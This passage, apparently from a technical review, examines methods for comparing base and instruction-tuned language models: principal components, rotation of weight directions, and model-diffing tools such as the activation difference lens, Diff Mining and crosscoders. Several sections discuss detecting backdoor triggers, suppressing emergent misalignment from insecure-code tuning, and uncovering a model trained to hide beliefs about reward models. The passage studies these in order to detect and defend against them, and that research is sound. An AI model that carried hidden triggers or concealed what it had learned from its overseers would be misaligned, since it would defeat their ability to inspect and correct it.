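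These differences are small. If ChatGPT can label about 60% of each model's 9,600 word lists, as it could in the middle layers, each model has about 5,760 labels. Vicuna would then have about 47 more coding labels than LLaMA, or about one and a half more per layer.

### Word pairs in attention heads

For attention heads, Wu and colleagues compared the 100 most frequent word pairs of each head before and after tuning. They measured overlap as the number of shared pairs divided by the number of distinct pairs across both lists, so lists that share 80 pairs have an overlap of 80/120, or 67%. The overlap was smaller in deeper layers, and in the last layer of Vicuna it ranged from 60% to 74%.

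They then asked whether the new pairs involve verbs that are common in instructions, such as "write", "create" and "classify". For each of 45 such verbs, they computed the share of heads in which the number of pairs containing the verb had gone up, counting only heads in which that number had changed. A share of 50% means no overall effect. They used a set of 3,000 frequent verbs for comparison.

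| Layers | LLaMA: instruction verbs | LLaMA: general verbs | p | Mistral: instruction verbs | Mistral: general verbs | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 65.96% | 49.61% | 0.0050 | 68.92% | 52.72% | 0.0114 |
| 9–16 | 62.30% | 50.72% | 0.1330 | 55.62% | 51.84% | 0.6700 |
| 17–24 | 52.15% | 50.87% | 0.8785 | 66.92% | 52.95% | 0.0643 |
| 25–32 | 43.49% | 48.71% | 0.4856 | 57.04% | 52.13% | 0.5697 |

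This is the most convincing part of the comparison. It has a control group, its spread is measured across verbs rather than across repeated runs of an annotator, and the same layers stand out in two model families. So instruction verbs probably gained pairs in the lowest layers, even though the heads as a whole changed most in the highest layers.

The evidence that the effect is confined to the lowest layers is weaker. If Wu and colleagues used an ordinary t-test, the p-values imply that the comparison included only about 30 of the 45 instruction verbs for LLaMA's first eight layers, and perhaps 13 to 18 for the later groups. Tests with so few verbs can easily miss a real effect. In Mistral, the gain in layers 17 to 24 is nearly as large as in layers 1 to 8.

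It is also unclear whether the heads themselves caused the gain. The word pairs depend on the input embeddings as well as the query and key weights, and instruction tuning can change both. If tuning moved the embedding of "write", that verb could gain pairs in many heads whose own weights had hardly changed. Computing both sets of pairs with LLaMA's embeddings would show whether changes in the heads' weights caused the gain.

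In Vicuna, the pair of last-layer columns that links computer terms gained links between "GPU" and "motherboard" and between "tab" and "keyboard", and lost the link between "dense" and "bright". But it also gained links between "mongo" and the German words "staat" and "orden". Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that tuning sharpens what a column already does.

### What the p-values measure

For the feed-forward labels, the five runs differ only in ChatGPT's answers, so the spread between them measures how consistent ChatGPT is. A small p-value therefore means that ChatGPT would probably find the same gap if it labelled these two models again. It does not show that instruction tuning in general produces such a gap.

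One symptom is that more labelling runs would make almost any gap statistically significant. For math in LLaMA and Vicuna, the averages differ by 0.17 points and p is 0.52. With 50 runs instead of five, and the same averages and spreads, p would be about 0.02, although we would know nothing more about the effect of tuning.

Even on their own terms, most of the results are fragile. With eight tests per family, there is a substantial chance that at least one will fall below 0.05 by luck. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/8, or 0.00625. Only the increases for coding and math in Mistral pass. (The writing result for LLaMA has a further problem. The other fifteen p-values roughly match a standard t-test on the published averages and spreads, but for writing those figures give about 0.004 instead of 0.0154. At least one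 of the published numbers must be wrong, and a p-value of 0.004 would pass.)

A fairer test would account for chance in which components the decomposition happens to return. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the labels of the two models were independent draws, with 5,760 labels each. The gap between two shares p₁ and p₂ would then have a standard error of

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/5,760 + p₂(1 − p₂)/5,760)

For coding in Mistral, the standard error is 0.86 points, so the observed gap of 2.18 points is 2.5 standard errors, below the Bonferroni threshold of 2.7. The gap for writing in LLaMA is 2.2 standard errors, and all other gaps are below 1.7.

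This calculation is too strict if most components survive tuning and keep their labels, because the two sets of labels are then far from independent. The rotation claim raises the question of whether they survive.

### The claim of rotation

Wu and colleagues write that feed-forward networks adapt "by slightly rotating the basis of their representation space". They infer this from the label shares, which moved between tasks but not between linguistic levels.

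Some rotation is guaranteed. Let the columns of P be all the principal components of a layer before tuning, and let the columns of P′ be those after tuning. Then

P′ = P (PᵀP′)

and the matrix in brackets is always a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. This would be true even if P′ came from an unrelated model of the same size. The claim has content only if it says how far the components turned, and label shares cannot supply that. A component could turn by 40 degrees and keep a label about coding, or turn by 5 degrees and lose it.

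Label shares can also change even if the components don't rotate, because the word lists depend on the output embeddings. For example, if tuning lengthened the embeddings of programming terms, those terms would enter more lists. This is a particular concern for Vicuna, because its developers tuned it on ShareGPT conversations, which also supplied the candidate words for the lists.

Later work has sometimes overstated the result. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), a study of how models process repeated words, cites the rotation as a sign of "deep representational changes rather than superficial formatting shifts". The original paper calls the rotation slight, and the label shares could not support a stronger claim.

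### How a small change can replace a component

Comparing labels component by component would not be much safer, because components can turn a long way when the weights barely change. Suppose a layer's scatter matrix has two eigenvalues close together, and tuning adds a small off-diagonal term:

C = (1.00, 0; 0, 0.99) and C + E = (1.00, 0.01; 0.01, 0.99)

where a semicolon separates the rows. The components of C are (1, 0) and (0, 1). For a symmetric matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c), the components turn by an angle θ with

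tan 2θ = 2b/(a − c) = 0.02/0.01 = 2

so θ is 31.7 degrees. The matrix has changed by about 1%. If the eigenvalues had been 1.00 and 0.50, the same term would have turned the components by only 1.1 degrees.

With the four-word vocabulary from the earlier examples, the word lists change as follows:

| Component | Before tuning | Top two words | After tuning | Top two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | butter, Tuesday | (0.85, 0.53) | butter, flour |
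| 2 | (0, 1) | flour, butter | (−0.53, 0.85) | flour, verdict |

The label "baking ingredients" has moved from the second component to the first. Anyone who compared the models rank by rank would report that component 1 had gained a concept and component 2 had lost one. There is still one label in total, but this is partly luck, because neither component would have had a label if the sign of the new first component had been reversed.

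Chandler Davis and William Kahan proved a general limit on this kind of turning in 1970. Let p be a component of C with eigenvalue λ, let p′ be the corresponding component of C + E, and let δ be the distance from λ to the nearest of the other eigenvalues of C + E. Then the angle θ between p and p′ satisfies

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖/δ

where ‖E‖ is the most that E can stretch a vector of length 1. The proof is short. Since Cp = λp, we have (C + E − λ)p = Ep. The part of p that is perpendicular to p′ has length sin θ, and the matrix on the left stretches it by a factor of at least δ. The result can't be longer than Ep, so δ sin θ ≤ ‖E‖.

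In the example, ‖E‖ is 0.01 and the other eigenvalue of C + E is 0.984, so δ is 0.016. The bound allows a turn of up to 38 degrees, and the actual turn is 32. When δ is smaller than ‖E‖, the bound does not limit the turn.

Eigenvalues are much more stable than components. No eigenvalue can change by more than ‖E‖, even when the eigenvalues are close together. LLaMA and Vicuna have almost the same explained-variance curve, but this does not show that their components still match.

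How far do real components turn? The random matrix of the same shape as Vicuna's output weights, with its closely spaced eigenvalues, gives a rough idea. For a small change, component i picks up an amount of component j equal to about

pᵢᵀE pⱼ / (λᵢ − λⱼ)

When the contributions from all the neighbours are added up, random noise 1% the size of the weights would turn a typical component by roughly 10 to 20 degrees. Noise of 5% would mix it thoroughly with its neighbours. These figures are only a guide, because Vicuna's eigenvalues are probably further apart and tuning is not random noise. The first thing to check would be how much tuning changed the weights, which Wu and colleagues do not report.

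### Rotation in other models

Other researchers have measured how far directions turn during fine-tuning, though mostly in different models. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned models, including versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, by computing the inner product of every singular vector of the base model with every singular vector of the tuned model. For the attention matrices shown in the paper, the large inner products lie mostly along the diagonal, so directions tend to keep both their orientation and their rank. The pattern was much weaker between two base models with the same architecture but different pretraining data.

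Tuning hardly changed the singular values except to scale them by a common factor. In the feed-forward output weights of Llama 3.1 8B, it multiplied the top 90% of singular values by 0.996 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0003. In the tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, He and Cao also replaced the singular values with those of the base model, rescaled by one factor per type of matrix. The model's score on a set of school math problems went from 85.1% to 85.6%, and its score on harder problems fell from 65.5% to 61.7%. What this model learned from tuning is therefore mostly in the directions, so it is at least sensible to compare them.

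*Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the leading directions of feed-forward weights also stay closely aligned after fine-tuning. The language models it tested are relatives of BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, so the result may not carry over to chat models. The alignment was weaker in deeper layers and for directions with smaller singular values. The Davis-Kahan bound suggests the second pattern, since the largest singular values usually have the widest gaps.

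*Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) reports the opposite. After fine-tuning, the top directions were nearly perpendicular to the original ones, while the lower directions stayed aligned. Both papers compare directions of the same rank, which may explain some of the conflict. If fine-tuning swaps the order of the first and second directions, this comparison gives a cosine of zero for both, even though the directions themselves are unchanged. A few such swaps at the top would leave the lower ranks unaffected, but a large update concentrated in the top directions would produce the same pattern of cosines.

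### Comparing subspaces

Principal angles avoid the problem of swaps by comparing whole subspaces. If the columns of A are the top k components of the base model and the columns of B are those of the tuned model, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the k principal angles. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) explains that an angle near zero indicates a direction that both subspaces contain, and an angle near 90 degrees indicates a direction that one contains and the other nearly lacks. In the example with eigenvalues 1.00 and 0.99, each component turned by 32 degrees but the plane they span stayed the same, so both principal angles are zero.

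A single number is often enough to compare the two models' subspaces. *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025) takes the top 128 directions before and after fine-tuning, sums the squared cosines between each new direction and all the old ones, and averages these sums. The result equals the average squared cosine of the principal angles. It is 1 for identical subspaces and averages k/d for unrelated ones, where k is the number of directions and d is the dimension of the full space. For Wu and colleagues' 300 components in 4,096 dimensions, the value expected by chance is about 0.073.

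Principal angles need a chance baseline as well, because large random subspaces always have some directions in common. For two random subspaces of dimension k in n dimensions, with k at most half of n, the smallest angle is given approximately by

cos² θ = 4 (k/n)(1 − k/n)

For the top 300 components, this is about 59 degrees. An angle of 50 degrees would therefore be evidence that the models still share something, even though it sounds like a large rotation.

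Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, show why the baseline matters. They fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on a card game and computed principal angles for a feed-forward input matrix in the first layer, using all of its singular vectors. The angles began at 25 to 30 degrees and rose smoothly toward 90, which they read as a rotation that is smallest for the leading directions. But principal angles are sorted by size, so they always rise, and they do not correspond to the ranks of the singular vectors. For Llama's matrix, which has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns, the formula puts the smallest angle between random subspaces at 25 degrees. Taken literally, the figures would mean that fine-tuning left almost nothing of the original directions, which is hard to reconcile with the other studies, so an error in the calculation seems more likely.

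Comparing the subspaces spanned by each model's top k components is also sensitive to the cutoff. With k = 300, components 300 and 301 explain almost the same variance, so tuning can easily swap them, and one principal angle then jumps to 90 degrees. The average squared cosine of the principal angles falls by only 1/300, so it is the better summary. Repeating the calculation for several values of k would show whether the cutoff matters.

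### Matching components and adding controls

A subspace has no label, so a study of concepts still has to compare individual components, but it can match them by direction instead of rank. One would match each component of the tuned model to the base component with the largest absolute cosine, using each base component at most once, and show the annotator both ends of every component. Pairs with an absolute cosine near 1 but different labels would show how noisy the labelling is. Tuning may have changed the components without a good match, or they may have mixed with close neighbours.

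Matching also gives a better test of the label shares. What matters is how many pairs gained a coding label and how many lost one. Take the net gain of 47 labels from LLaMA to Vicuna:

| Pairs that gained a coding label | Pairs that lost one | Net gain | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 103 | 47 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 953 | 47 | 1.1 |

The standard error is the square root of the number of pairs that changed, assuming the changes are independent. The published share is the same in both rows, but it would be good evidence of a shift toward coding only in the upper row. In the lower row, it would be indistinguishable from random relabelling.

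Neither calculation shows that instruction tuning, rather than further training of any kind, is the cause. Testing that requires a control, and the one that takes the least compute is to add random noise to LLaMA's weights, matched in size to the change that tuning made, and label the result. Training LLaMA further on ordinary text would be a more informative control. A second instruction-tuning run would show how much the shares vary between runs. For this, Wu and colleagues could have used Alpaca, a different instruction-tuned version of LLaMA that they had already used in another part of their study.

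Yu and colleagues exchanged the top 30 singular vectors between BERT models fine-tuned on different tasks, keeping each model's own singular values, and performance hardly suffered. Replacing the vectors with random ones clearly hurt it. They also fine-tuned an image model on the same pictures with either true or shuffled labels, and the singular vectors rotated much faster with shuffled labels. So the amount of rotation depends on what the model has to learn, but a large rotation is not by itself a sign of useful new knowledge, because it can be large even when the task makes no sense.

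One could also test the rotation claim by limiting rotation during tuning. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a penalty to the training objective,

λ ‖Uₖᵀ(W − W₀)Vₖ‖²

where W₀ is the original matrix and Uₖ and Vₖ hold its top k singular vectors. The penalty discourages changes in how the matrix maps its leading input directions to its leading output directions, and leaves the rest free. If the labels shifted toward coding just as much with the penalty as without it, changes within the leading directions could not be the reason.

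Some effects of tuning may be hard to see in any comparison of weights. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the activations of Gemma-2-9B before and after instruction tuning. The activations were similar at corresponding depths on ordinary web text, but diverged in the later layers on prompts that test instruction following. A list of components computed from the weights cannot show that a change matters only for certain prompts.

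### Word clusters in the output embeddings

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, compared base and instruction-tuned models by decomposing a different matrix, the output embeddings. This matrix has one row per token, so each component of its SVD gives every token a score without a vocabulary projection. Miyashita read the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each of the top 30 components in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and summarized each list with a coherence score, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of its 20 tokens.

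In Gemma, tuning left the lists unchanged, and every coherence score changed by less than 0.003. In Qwen, several lists changed from punctuation and brackets to Turkish, Korean and English words. The coherence of the second component, for instance, fell from 0.33 to 0.23. Miyashita concludes that tuning reassigned these components from symbols to conversational words.

The reassignment may be an artefact of Miyashita's method, which compares components by rank and reads only the end with positive scores. Qwen's second to twentieth singular values fall from 22.9 to 14.3, an average gap of less than 0.5, so a modest update could reorder or mix the components. If a component's sign flipped, its whole list would also change. Miyashita cites the Davis-Kahan theorem to explain why dominant directions should survive tuning, but the theorem's guarantee is weak where the gaps are this small. Checking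 other ranks and the negative ends for the punctuation lists would show whether they have really gone.

The finding most relevant to safety is that several Qwen components have top words Miyashita considered too offensive to print. These components appear in both the base and the tuned version, with similar coherence scores, so the clusters must have arisen in pretraining and survived tuning. Instability is less of a threat to this conclusion because it tends to make two models look less alike. The main weakness is that the words are unpublished, so readers cannot check how closely the two sets of lists agree or whether they would judge the words as Miyashita did. The clusters also have low coherence, below 0.20, and Miyashita describes them as spanning unrelated subjects.

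Miyashita argues from this that developers should check the output embeddings of base models before release, because safety tests on the tuned model could miss the problem. The check takes minutes and is worth running. But a cluster of offensive words in the output embeddings shows that the model stores those words in similar directions, which could help the model avoid them. Instruction tuning clearly changed how Gemma responds to people but barely changed the top components of its output embeddings, so a cluster that remains there after tuning is weak evidence about whether the tuned model will use the words.

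## Decomposing the difference between two models

Wu and colleagues decomposed each model separately and then compared the labels. One can instead subtract the base model from the tuned model first and decompose the difference. This removes everything the two models share before labelling starts, and leaves no components to match between them.

### Subtracting first

To compare weights, a researcher computes ΔW = W_tuned − W_base and uses an SVD to find its strongest directions. To compare activations, the researcher runs both models on the same text, records the difference δ = h_tuned − h_base at every token, and takes the principal components of these differences.

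Suppose a layer has two neurons that write (10, 0) and (0, 5), and tuning adds (0.1, 0.1) to the first. The squared entries of the change add up to 0.02, compared with 125 for the original weights, so the change is about 0.016% of the total. With the four-word vocabulary from the earlier examples, and without centring, the SVD gives:

| Matrix | First direction | Top two words | Second direction | Top two words |
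|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | (1, 0) | butter, Tuesday | (0, 1) | flour, butter |
| Tuned weights | (1.00, 0.01) | butter, Tuesday | (−0.01, 1.00) | flour, butter |
| Difference | (0.71, 0.71) | butter, flour | none | |

Tuning changed the weights, but the first two rows don't show it. The difference, ΔW, has a single component, and "baking ingredients" is a fair label for it. Its singular value is only 0.14, compared with 10 for the largest in the base weights, so a clear label doesn't mean that the change has much effect. When a ΔW has several components with similar singular values, they are as unstable as those of any other matrix.

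Weight differences and activation differences answer separate questions. If a feed-forward layer's neurons have activations a in the base model and a′ in the tuned one, the layer's output changes by

W′ᵀa′ − Wᵀa = ΔWᵀa + W′ᵀ(a′ − a)

The first term comes from the change in the layer's own output weights. The second comes from neurons that now fire differently, often because earlier layers have changed. An SVD of ΔW therefore locates a change in a particular matrix. Activation differences combine the effects of many changes, but they capture those effects only on the texts the researcher chose.

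### New directions after low-rank tuning

Many developers tune models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns only a change of the form ΔW = BA. B and A are thin matrices, so ΔW has a low rank r and its SVD has at most r components.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for traces of this change in the tuned matrix without subtracting the base matrix. They took the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values in each tuned matrix and measured their cosine similarity with every singular vector of the base matrix. If all of a vector's similarities were below a threshold, they called it an intruder dimension. Such vectors can exist even though the base directions span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, a vector spread evenly over all the base directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with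 each.

In LLaMA2-7B tuned on code or maths, LoRA produced intruders at LoRA ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, produced almost none, even with thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9. So a LoRA change can be strong enough to appear among the tuned model's top components, while a change from full fine-tuning is more like the one in the baking example and is easier to find by subtraction. An intruder also moves every component below it down one place, which disrupts any comparison that matches components by their place in the order.

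In a LLaMA2-7B model tuned on maths, intruders did more harm than good. When Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the largest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength, accuracy on the maths task fell by 0.1%, but the damage that tuning had done to the model's other abilities fell by a third. Shrinking original components of similar strength made the damage worse. The researchers didn't label the intruders, so we know where part of the change from tuning is but not what it represents.

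### Reading the weight change

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, attach labels to the components of ΔW. They decompose the change in two matrices per layer, the attention output matrix and the feed-forward output weights, and keep the top 20 output-side singular vectors of each. While the tuned model processes text, they record the cosine similarity between its activations and each vector. They flag text as anomalous when a similarity falls outside the range seen so far.

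They first tested this on models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine setups, the method flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered responses, with a false positive rate below 1%. In the ninth it flagged 67%, although their summary gives the 93% to 100% range for all nine. They blame the low figure on trigger words, such as "OpenAI", that are common in ordinary traffic.

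Subtracting the original model's weights seems to matter. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the tuned weights alone, detection ranged from perfect in some models to nearly random in others. Principal components of the tuned model's activations separated prompts with and without the trigger when the data included 313 harmful prompts with the trigger, but not when it included only ten.

To find out what ordinary instruction tuning had changed, they ran a million chat transcripts through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.1 described each direction in at most ten words, based on the ten transcripts with the highest similarity to it and the ten with the lowest. The table gives the share of labels that contain certain words:

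| Word in the label | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| refusal | 1.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| math or formula | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| step | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| emoji | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Midjourney (an image generator) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| multilingual | 49.8% | 66.5% | 47.1% |

Some of these differences predict behaviour. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The labels correctly single out Qwen, but they don't show that OLMo uses emoji about four times as often as Llama. On 30 competition maths problems, Qwen used the word "first" in 77% of its answers, Llama in 70% and OLMo in 30%, which fits the "step" labels.

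OLMo's tuning data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could also check the labels against it. About 0.1% of the examples involve Midjourney, and three directions have labels that mention it. But political content makes up 2% to 4% of the data and has no direction. They argue that a topic can be present in the data without changing the model. This is reasonable, but it makes the labels hard to refute.

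A bigger concern is that the labels come from the transcripts. If the transcripts contain many Midjourney prompts, which look unlike other text, those prompts could end up at the extreme of almost any direction. All three models have Midjourney labels, and around half or more of each model's labels mention "multilingual", as we would expect if much of the labels' content came from the transcripts. Labelling random directions with the same transcripts would show how much of it does.

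An investigator could probably identify a narrow tuning goal in this way, as long as some of the traffic relates to it. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, many of the extreme transcripts were about Harry Potter. For general instruction tuning, the labels suggest behaviours to test but, even together, do not describe the goal.

### Removing components during training

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses interpreted components to prevent such side effects. In one version, researchers interpret principal components of activation differences and pick out the unwanted ones. In the other, they pick out sparse autoencoder features. They then tune the model while removing each unwanted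 direction p from the residual stream:

h ← h − (h · p)p

The model can still learn the task, but not by using that direction.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) compares both versions of CAFT with its own method, GRASP, on a 32-billion-parameter coding model. The intended task is to write insecure code, so a high task score means the training worked. The model scored 39.9% before tuning.

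| Method | Misaligned answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with sparse autoencoder features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Principal components prevented most of the misalignment, while sparse autoencoder features prevented less than half of it but reduced task performance slightly less. PCA did better here than in most of its tests against sparse autoencoders, possibly because PCA of the differences only has to find the few directions that tuning changed most, which suits a method that ranks directions by variance. Barez and colleagues also note that PCA can outperform sparse autoencoders in some tests of locating a concept.

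Researchers chose which directions to remove, so the comparison tests their judgement as well as the decompositions, and removing more features might have brought the two versions closer. These figures also leave out incoherent answers. Including them raises the rate for ordinary fine-tuning from 4.0% to 59.1%, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues give no CAFT results that include them.

GRASP does without labels. It tunes the model once with LoRA, takes the first singular pair u, v of ΔW for each matrix, and discards the rest. It then tunes the original model again, and at each step subtracts from the gradient g, the direction of the next weight update, its part along that pair:

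g ← g − (uᵀgv) uvᵀ

Unlike CAFT, this leaves alone whatever the model already did with the direction and only stops tuning from adding to it.

The argument for using the first pair is that every example of insecure code comes from the same implied malicious author, so the effects of that persona on the weights add up along one direction. The task itself involves many separate skills, which spread over many directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that, apart from noise that shrinks as the dataset grows, the cosines of u and v with the persona's true directions have a product of at least

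1 − 2t/(s√r)

where s is the average strength of the persona in the gradient, t is the strength of the task, and r is the number of directions over which the task spreads. If the task is half as strong as the persona and spreads over 25 directions, the bound is 1 − 2 × 0.5/5, or 0.8.

GRASP's weak point is its assumption that the unwanted trait is stronger than the task. If a developer tunes a model on a simple task with no such trait, the first component may be the task, and GRASP would suppress what the developer wanted. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the top singular vectors before removing anything, but this again requires a reliable label. An investigator can't learn anything about the tuning goal from GRASP alone.

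### The average activation difference

Centring can hide a change that tuning makes to every token, just as it could hide the concept shared by all the positive examples in *AxBench*. If tuning pushes every token equally toward baking, that push appears in the average difference but not in the principal components.

The activation difference lens is a way to interpret the average δ directly. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) run the original and tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and average δ in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. They turn each average into words with vocabulary projection and with Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt about repeating words and records what the model predicts next. They also add a multiple of the average to the tuned model's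 activations while it answers unrelated questions. For example, a model tuned on cake recipes then gives baking instructions when asked for a joke about physicists.

A GPT-5 agent then used these results to guess what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned to do, and another language model graded the guesses from 1 to 5. Each fine-tuned model had learned to state false facts, give harmful advice, express a love of cats or play a word-guessing game.

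| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results only | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions to the models, no lens results | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 usually requires only the general topic, such as cake baking, while higher grades require details. So an investigator using the lens can reliably identify the subject of a narrow tuning run, but much less often exactly what the model learned.

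Minder, Slocum and colleagues themselves argue that these models may be unrealistically easy cases. When every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by representing "cake" whatever the text. They tested this by setting the tuned model's activation along the average difference to the base model's value. Predictions of the tuning data got worse in all three models tested. In two of the three, predictions of ordinary text improved, which suggests overfitting.

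Mixing ordinary text into the tuning data removes much of the signal. Adding one part ordinary text to ten parts tuning data weakened it substantially, and with equal parts no agent averaged a grade above 2. Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well from the mixed data, however, which may explain some of the loss. Ordinary chat tuning left little or no readable trace in the average, so the lens would probably have revealed little about the change from LLaMA to Vicuna.

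### Differences in word scores

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that the two models give to each possible next token. The method runs both models on about 1,000 web texts and, at each of the first 30 positions in each text, lists the 100 tokens whose scores tuning raised most. The tokens that appear most often in these lists describe the tuning, without a separate step to turn a direction into words.

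Diff Mining is similar to the other methods. If tuning leaves the output embeddings unchanged, and ignoring the final normalisation, the score of a token with output embedding e changes by δ · e, where δ is the activation difference after the last layer. Diff Mining therefore amounts to projecting the difference onto the vocabulary at every position and then counting tokens. A token that rises only in certain contexts can still accumulate a high count, whereas an average over all contexts may hide it. Kocher and colleagues report that Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the activation difference lens at every mixing ratio they tried, including two parts ordinary text to one part tuning data, and that the agent's guesses improved accordingly.

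A single list can't separate several tuning goals, so they also factor the table of score changes, with one row per position and one column per token:

M ≈ AB

Non-negative matrix factorisation requires all entries of A and B to be zero or positive. Each row of B is a topic with a weight for every token, and A records how strongly each topic appears at each position. Like PCA, the method summarises many vectors with a few, but its topics need not be perpendicular and have no negative end for an annotator to overlook. For a model tuned on false facts about cakes and code comments, one of the five topics was about baking and another about scripts and code. A third consisted of fragments in capitals from the headings of the training documents.

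The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold 52 odd beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then trained to hide them. Diff Mining produced words related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" is an impressive match, because one of the beliefs is that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. "Kotlin", "Scala" and "JavaScript" are less impressive, because a reader can't tell from the words what the beliefs about those programming languages are, and Kocher and colleagues matched them using the full list of beliefs. With 52 beliefs on so many subjects, some matches would occur by chance, and running the same matching on an unrelated tuned model would show how many. Still, an investigator who had the words from Diff Mining would know which subjects to ask about.

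Finding rare behaviour depends on the choice of text here too. Words for colours, which point to a belief about answers in Spanish, appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text.

### Describing a difference in sentences

A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of words with a written description. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text, and a second model reconstructs the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so it needs no labelled examples. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave such verbalisers the difference between two models' activations, without decomposing it first.

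The verbalisers had learned from single activations, so they might not have been able to describe a difference between activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this by combining activations for analogies such as king − man + woman. The descriptions contained the expected word (here "queen") 80% to 87% of the time, and almost never contained the subtracted word.

They then tried to recover secret words from models tuned to give hints about a word without saying it. There were 20 such models for each of four original models, from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.3-70B. For most of the tuned models, at least one of several descriptions named the secret. The best positions came before the user's prompt, so the tuned model did not have to receive a question or write anything. The success with "book" is weak evidence, because the verbalisers mentioned books for nearly every model.

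Results were weaker for a broader goal. On three models tuned on harmful advice, an agent with these descriptions averaged a grade of 2.67 out of 5. It averaged 3.55 with the activation difference lens, 3.18 with activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations), and 1.80 when it could only ask the models five questions. Many descriptions began with the style of the text, as in "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure", and the agent mistook the style for the main finding.

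The verbaliser also rescales every vector to the same length before describing it, so a negligible difference gets as full a description as a large one. An investigator has to check the size of the difference separately.

Further training on differences helped Qwen's verbaliser much more than Gemma-3-12B's. On seven secret-word models held out from training, Qwen's verbaliser named the right secret in 35.8% of descriptions, up from 9.2%, and seldom named another model's secret. Gemma's rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

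### Sparse features of two models

Sparse autoencoders can compare two models in several ways. The method closest to PCA of activation differences trains an autoencoder on those differences, δ, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) does.

A crosscoder, the more common choice, learns one set of features for both models. Each feature j has a single activation but two output directions, one for rebuilding the base model's activations and one for the tuned model's. If the lengths of these directions are b and c, the score

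½ (1 + (c − b)/max(b, c))

is 0 for a feature that only the base model uses, ½ for one that both use equally, and 1 for one that only the tuned model uses. Researchers label the features above 0.9, usually from the texts that activate them most, as a description of what tuning added.

The training method can itself create features that appear to belong to only one model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version and found 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat model, but most did not. The usual sparsity penalty grows with the length of each direction, so it can shrink a weak but real base direction to zero. The crosscoder can also represent the same concept through other features in the base model. Keeping a fixed number of the most active features,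 instead of penalising length, largely solved both problems. The remaining chat-only features had clear labels, including false information, personal questions and several triggers for refusal.

An investigator could tell from such labels that the tuning had produced a cautious chat assistant. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) says that ordinary crosscoders are not sensitive enough to recover narrower changes. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains that the training objective favours shared features because they reduce the error for both models at once.

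Tuning may also add few new features. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. The reconstructions were only 7% to 9% worse, and most of that loss came from switching to chat text rather than switching models. When the two models' activations clearly differed on the same token, at most about half of the active features were the same. They conclude that tuning mainly changes when existing features are active.

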